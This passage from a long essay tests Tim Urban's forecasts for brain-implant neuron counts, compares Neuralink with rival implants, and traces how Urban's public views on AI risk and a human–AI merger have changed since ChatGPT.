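Going from 500 neurons to 1,000,000 by adding 500 every 18 months would take 1,999 steps, or about 3,000 years. If the number doubles instead, it has to double about 11 times (log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 500) ≈ 11). That takes about 16 years at 18 months per doubling, the rate Urban gives for transistors on a chip. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at 50 years of recordings in all kinds of animals and found that the number doubled every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would take about 81 years.

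| Growth pattern | Neurons expected by December 2026 | One million reached |
|---|---|---|
| 500 more every 18 months | about 3,700 | about 5016 (Urban: 5017) |
| Doubling every 18 months | about 43,000 | about 2033 (Urban: 2034) |
| Doubling every 7.4 years | about 1,200 | about 2098 (Urban: end of the century) |

At the slowest rate of doubling, recording all of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons would take until the 2220s. Urban predicts this, which he calls a complete "wizard hat", for 2225.

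Neuralink's count of 1,024 electrodes doesn't necessarily match the bottom row, because the number of electrodes can differ from the number of neurons recorded. An electrode is a metal contact, and a channel is a separate stream of data from the electronics, usually one per electrode. The number of neurons depends on how many active cells are near each contact. Software can often tell several nearby cells apart by the shapes of their electrical pulses, while an electrode with no active cell beside it adds none to the count.

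Urban's figures for 2017 imply about 2.5 neurons per electrode. At that ratio, Neuralink's implant would record about 2,600 neurons, which is between the two slower patterns. At half a neuron per electrode, it would record about 500, which would mean no progress since 2017. At any plausible ratio, the total is far below the fastest pattern's 43,000, so the industry has not found the equivalent of the computer chip that Urban hoped for. It is too early to tell the two slower patterns apart, because adding 500 neurons at a time stays ahead of the slower doubling for more than 30 years.

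Arbaugh's case also suggests that the number of electrodes matters less than Urban thought, at least for moving a cursor. If 85% of his electrodes stopped working, he had about 154 left, fewer than the highest number anyone had in 2017, yet he still reached 8 bits per second. Some of the retracted threads may have kept picking up a signal, but better software seems to have helped him more than the missing electrodes would have.

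The electrode count is easier to track. It rose from 200 to 1,024 in under ten years, doubling about every four years. At that pace it would reach a million around 2067, though two data points are hardly enough to show a trend. In January 2026 Musk promised an implant with "3X capability" later in the year. If that meant three times as many electrodes, and the new pace held, the count would reach a million in the late 2040s.

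Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University recorded a million neurons at once in 2021, but in a mouse and with a microscope, taking about two readings a second. The method requires neurons engineered to light up when they are active and an animal whose head stays fixed under the microscope, so it is not much help in building a "wizard hat", Urban's term for a brain interface that a person could walk around with.

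#### Two rival implants

Precision Neuroscience's implant has 1,024 electrodes, the same number as Neuralink's, on a film the size of a postage stamp. Hale (2025) reports in *Precision Neuroscience study explores first human recipients* that the FDA cleared it that year. The film lies on the surface of the brain, where each electrode picks up the combined signals of many neurons. In pigs, the company's researchers could still record separate signals from electrodes only 0.3 millimetres apart, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*. The human recordings came from the short periods when patients were awake during brain surgery, far less time than 69 hours a week of use at home.

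In March 2026 China approved NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp things. China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) calls it the first invasive brain–machine interface to gain market approval. That description excludes hearing implants and other devices that only stimulate nerves, some of which have been on sale for decades. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that doctors tested NEO in 32 people. The user imagines moving a hand, and a robotic hand makes the movement.

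NEO has only 8 electrodes, which sit outside the membrane that covers the brain, according to WIRED's *China Approves the First Brain Chips for Sale* (2026). A standard research array in 2017 had 100. Paradromics, a competitor, warns in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* against concluding that China has pulled ahead. But NEO shows that a company can reach the market sooner with a device that does one useful thing without entering the brain. That is good for patients, but it gives companies a reason to build something other than a whole-brain interface.

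### AI against implants

Musk's forecast about Dota 2 took two years to come true. In April 2019 OpenAI's system beat the reigning world champions, though under rules that limited the choice of characters. Musk was also right that AI would move beyond games. As of late 2026, the leading systems can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though they have not mastered everything that people do.

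What implants can do has changed much less. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* already described paralysed people playing a video game by thought and picking up a mug of coffee with a robotic arm. Neuralink's users do much the same things faster, at home and without a wire through the skull. Their implants record from the brain but send nothing into it, so they cannot make an AI's ideas feel like the user's own. Neuralink is developing a separate implant, Blindsight, that would send visual information into the brains of blind people. That would be a start, although seeing a shape is very different from receiving an idea.

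More than a billion people now use AI, while Neuralink has implanted its device in a few dozen. The merger with AI was supposed to protect people by giving billions of them a share of its power, so the number of users is the right measure for that purpose. It is weak evidence of how good the implants are, because AI is a consumer product and the implants are still in a medical trial.

Urban's idea of the Human Colossus explains the gap fairly well. Investors can make money from AI at every stage, and a developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day. An implant company has to operate on people one at a time, follow them for months or years, and satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything. Nobody has yet made the breakthrough that would draw large investments into implants, and investors have put their money into AI.

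AI could speed up the design of implants and the decoding of brain signals, and this is probably the best hope for Musk's timetable. But better designs will still need trials, and testing whether a device lasts ten years in a brain takes ten years. An AI clever enough to get around that might already be the superintelligence that the implants were meant to precede. If Naam is right about 2067, people would have to hold AI back for another four decades for the implants to come first, but Musk proposed the merger because he had given up on holding AI back.

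### What became of OpenAI and the merger

OpenAI did not remain the open, non-profit laboratory that Urban described. Musk left its board in 2018, and a year later it created a profit-making arm. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training data secret, citing competition and safety. It has since published some models for anyone to download, but not its strongest ones. In March 2023, Musk signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Four months later he launched his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Companies now compete to build powerful AI, as Musk wanted, and no single one controls it. But a handful of very rich companies, including his, own the strongest systems, whereas Urban imagined thousands of independent makers.

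Musk still thinks that people and machines will become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. In his January 2026 remarks, though, he promoted implants as a way to increase people's intelligence, senses and bandwidth rather than as protection against AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also backed a merger, writing in 2017 that it was probably the best case for humanity because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. The company is still doing basic research and hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without placing electrodes in brain tissue. It describes its aim as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to increase human ability and agency, which people could want whether or not it made AI safer.

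## What has Urban said about AI since ChatGPT, and has he changed his mind?

Urban's known public remarks about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are few and short. None shows that he has changed his mind, but his emphasis has shifted. In 2022 he was looking forward to an AI that would plan his meals, and by 2025 he was recommending a book whose authors expect superintelligence to kill everyone. He spoke about AI at more length before ChatGPT, so any comparison has to start with those earlier remarks.

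### Before ChatGPT

In January 2018, less than nine months after the Neuralink essay, Urban told Y Combinator that people alive today had woken up inside a thriller. He compared the story of our species to a 500-page book in which each page covers two centuries. The first 450 pages are about hunter-gatherers, and the Industrial Revolution comes at the top of page 500. He said page 501 would bring either "the coolest story for humans" or the end of the book.

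Urban described technology as "a monster god that is on the horizon running towards us". He said that whether it turned out kind or cruel would depend on what people did now, and he was scared that the people building it were mostly trying to succeed in their own careers. He didn't expect them to become less selfish, so he wanted to make AI safety glamorous enough that selfish people would choose it. Anyone who made a breakthrough would be on magazine covers and win something like a Nobel Prize, and the cleverest students would compete to join the field.

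In 2018 Urban argued that people chase money because their culture admires it, and that they would chase something else if the culture changed. This is more hopeful than the Neuralink essay, in which the Human Colossus pursues only what makes money, because it would give people some control over what the Colossus builds. He still thought AI development was "happening automatically", and he asked for safety research to catch up with it, not for anyone to slow it down.

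His plan would also be difficult in practice, because it is hard to give someone a prize for a disaster that doesn't happen. So far, people have mostly become famous in AI for building it. Even Geoffrey Hinton, probably the best-known scientist now warning about the danger, won his Nobel Prize for work that helped create the technology. Urban's own posts may also have encouraged people to build AI. After a talk, two students told him that because of his posts, one was going to work at SpaceX and the other in AI. He reckoned this was worth 120 years of human effort on important things, but he didn't say whether the second student planned to work on making AI safer or only on building it.

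Urban said less about his own beliefs. When people asked for his stance on AI, he would describe one person's view, then another's, and add, "This one seems a little more credible to me, but who knows?" He explained that on a subject he had only researched, any conviction he felt would come from something he had read. For the 2015 essay he read three books and about 200 articles in roughly two weeks, and "didn't talk to a soul". He gave no date for AGI, though he readily made dated forecasts about other things, including a billion users of virtual reality and people on Mars within ten years. Neither looks likely with about a year to go.

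In a talk at Wharton, he similarly complained that people were rushing towards more intelligent technology without thinking enough about what it would do to them. Knowledge at Wharton gives no date for the talk, but its report describes Mark Zuckerberg as the head of Facebook, so the talk probably took place before the company changed its name in October 2021.

#### The 2022 interviews

In early 2022 Urban talked to the AI researcher Lex Fridman on episode 264 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Tim Urban*. He now pictured humanity in an enormous canoe, approaching a fork in the river with utopia on one side and dystopia on the other. He thought a merely okay outcome was unlikely, because technology was advancing so fast that the future was "probably gonna be really good or really bad". He worried most about how people were steering. He said political tribalism had left "the big American brain"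 "drunk at the wheel" just as people were about to face very large decisions.

When Fridman asked about AI safety, Urban answered that "there's a lot to be scared of for sure", because people are not very smart and are easy to manipulate. He then described a future that excited him, in which sensors in his blood would send data to an AI with access to his genome, goals and calendar. The AI would tell him when he could have his last coffee of the day, and a drone would deliver the perfect meal through a slot in his wall. He expected many people to find this dystopian but thought they were wrong.

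This was an odd answer to a question about safety. An AI that knows you better than you know yourself, and that you are used to obeying, is well placed to manipulate you. Urban had raised the danger of manipulation a minute earlier, but he did not make the connection. He and Fridman did agree that companies might misuse the data and that people must be free to speak out when they do. Speaking out can help against bad companies, but it would do less about a system with goals of its own.

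Urban was still very keen on Neuralink. He called it Musk's most ambitious project, more ambitious than colonising Mars, and thought that if it worked, people would divide history into before and after, as they do with BC and AD. He also said it was a "maybe", and that Musk and his engineers would be the first to admit it. He looked forward to hearing music without headphones, to designers beaming a dress from their heads onto a screen, and to eight people in a room having one thought together.

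He repeated Musk's complaint about the low bandwidth of speech, with a new illustration. Someone who comes out of a horror film has to put a complicated experience into one of a few buckets, with labels such as "terrifying" and "creepy", and the listener, who sees only the label, has to guess what is inside. In 2017 Musk had used low bandwidth to argue that people need a faster link with AI, or it will leave them behind. Urban used it here to argue that people could understand one another better. His case is much easier to believe because it needs no assumptions about AI's goals. In his answer on AI safety, he mentioned the implant only as a possible way of measuring his mood.

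In an April 2022 phone call, reported in Sinow's *Tim, The Article* (2022), Urban again said he wanted an AI to read his glucose and blood pressure and tell him what to eat. He expected unforeseen consequences, some of them "negative and scary", but added that "my gut suggests that in 2060, we will be happier". The call took place before ChatGPT's release, but the article came out about two weeks after it, on 16 December 2022. Sinow thought Urban's answers would probably be much the same if she asked him again.

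### Since ChatGPT

Urban's book *What's Our Problem?* came out in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT. The book is about politics, but it relates to AI because Urban thinks people will need to make good collective decisions about powerful technology and are getting worse at making them. Sloww's *Self-Help for Societies*, a summary of the book, quotes him asking why, "with the stakes so high, would we be going backward in wisdom?"

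He had explained the reasoning on the Lex Fridman Podcast the year before. He said that none of the futures he likes to write about will matter if Americans squabble their way into something like a civil war first. His example of a coming decision was whether to let parents pick the embryo with the highest IQ. He wanted more of what he calls idea labs, groups in which people attack one another's ideas without anyone taking offence, so that bad ideas fall and good ones survive. In an echo chamber, by contrast, members treat an idea as sacred and punish anyone who criticises it. Urban described good science as flawed, middling scientists "creating super intelligence" together, which is the Human Colossus again, except that this time it could get stupider.

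Better arguments would presumably help people deal with AI, as they would with almost anything. But the plan is slow, and it leaves open what people should decide once they are arguing well. Urban told Sinow that the book began as a 200,000-word draft and took him a very long time, so for several years he seems to have put much more effort into this problem than into AI. The day before publication, he spoke to Fridman again in episode 360 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Tim Urban*. Its chapters cover topics from human history to social justice and free speech, but none is about AI.

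Urban also recorded a bonus segment for the podcast of Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor. According to the show notes from CAFE, its producer, he explained why he considers AI "a more existential issue than climate change". The notes are undated, but the main episode's title mentions polarisation, so he was probably promoting the book or about to. The comparison alone doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is. But in early 2022 he had told Fridman that he thought of climate change as "a truly existential thing", though he was hopeful about it and had not studied it closely. If he still thought so, ranking AI above it was a serious warning.

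#### The post of May 2023

In May 2023 Urban (@waitbutwhy) wrote on Twitter that, whether you are an optimist or a pessimist, we face "existential risk at worst and a vastly different future world at best". So he suggested enjoying the present world while it lasts, by visiting the places you have always wanted to see, spending time with the people you love and savouring each sunny Saturday. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the post in *AI #13* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI.

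Mowshowitz put this under the heading "People Are Worried About AI Killing Us", but described Urban as "an unknown amount of worried", which seems right. The post does not mention AI. It came up when a reader, Mike Young, objected that Urban was being weirdly dark and had left out the chance that AI would make the future vastly better. "Definitely," Urban replied, "but why not play it safe!" If the world didn't change so much, people would just have enjoyed themselves more than they needed to.

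So he still accepted, as he had in 2015, both that AI might be wonderful and that something might end humanity. But in 2015 he wanted everybody to think and talk about AI, and here he was telling people how to live with a future they apparently couldn't do much about. Mowshowitz agreed that people should savour their lives, but pointed out that they could also fight for a good outcome. He recommended this to anyone who could find a promising way to do it, even one that would very probably have no effect.

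#### The endorsement of 2025

Urban's strongest statement is his endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Muehlhauser worked when he reviewed Urban's 2015 essay. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Urban wrote that it "may prove to be the most important book of our time". He said Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people are nowhere near ready to build superintelligence safely and are on a fast track to extinction, and he described the book as an urgent plea for us to "save ourselves while we still can".

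In his endorsement, Urban was careful to attribute the forecast of extinction to Yudkowsky and Soares, and he neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Others who endorsed the book stated their own positions. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was leading to human extinction, but recommended the book anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was 70% confident that each reader would one day admit that everyone should have listened to Yudkowsky and Soares. Urban also hedged by writing that the book "may prove" important, since it would prove important if its authors were right or if it changed what governments did.

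The marketing was less careful. Bookrastinating (2025), a website for readers, gives the book's publication date as 16 September 2025 and quotes Urban's praise but omits his sentence about what the authors believe.

Still, people don't usually endorse a book like this if they think its argument is silly. Urban presumably thinks, as he did in 2015, that the danger is real enough that many more people should read about it.

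*The Last Invention*, an eight-part podcast series about AI by the reporters Andy Mills and Gregory Warner, came out a few weeks later. Sam Harris previewed the series on his own podcast, in Making Sense's *The Last Invention* (2025), and named Urban among the people Mills and Warner had interviewed.

### 2015, 2017 and now

| Question | 2015 | 2017 | Since ChatGPT | Has his view changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
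| When will AGI come? | About 2040, based on a survey | No date | No date | Not stated |
| How fast would superintelligence follow? | About 20 years later, perhaps far faster | No figure | No figure | Not stated |
| How likely is disaster? | No probability of his own | No probability, but plan for the worst | No probability; "existential risk at worst" | Not stated |
| Which camp does he lean to? | Torn between hope and fear | Still torn | Praises a book from the worried camp without saying he agrees | Not stated |
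| What should people do? | Be very cautious; think and talk about AI | Do whatever improves the odds, perhaps including a merger | Argue better; enjoy the present; read Yudkowsky and Soares | Wish for public attention: unchanged. Merger: not stated |

The only hint about dates is the year 2060, which Urban gave in 2015 as his estimate for superintelligence. Seven years later, he described to Sinow a 2060 in which AI catches cancers early and tells people when to exercise. That sounds much tamer than a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. Perhaps he no longer expected superintelligence by 2060, but more likely he picked a round number and an example that was easy to picture over the phone.

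It is harder to judge which camp he is in. The endorsement and the comparison with climate change both suggest that he has become more worried since 2022, when he talked far more about meals than about extinction. But endorsers are asked to praise a particular book, and nobody had asked him there about the good things AI might do. When Young brought those up in May 2023, Urban agreed at once. It seems slightly more likely than not that he has become more worried, but he hasn't said so.

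Urban doesn't appear to have published a review of his 2015 essay, though others have revisited it. The blog post *Quote of the Day* (2026) called the essay "almost chilling" and compared its predictions to the day's headlines. But the passages it quotes are about existential risk and about superintelligence as "the last invention we'll ever make". They describe what is at stake, and eleven years of headlines can't show whether they were right. Urban's dates would be a better test, and it would be interesting to know whether he still stands by them.

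He also seems to have stopped presenting a merger with AI as protection. Neither his May 2023 post nor the endorsement mentions it, and in 2022 he wanted brain implants for other reasons. That isn't evidence that he has rejected the idea, which he only half believed in 2017.

Musk's case for merging with AI fits awkwardly with the book Urban endorsed in 2025. Musk starts from the claim that nobody will stop AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. There is much less reason to hurry into brain surgery if governments can stop AI. But if nobody can, as Urban implied in 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for something impossible. Urban hasn't said whether he thinks a halt could work.
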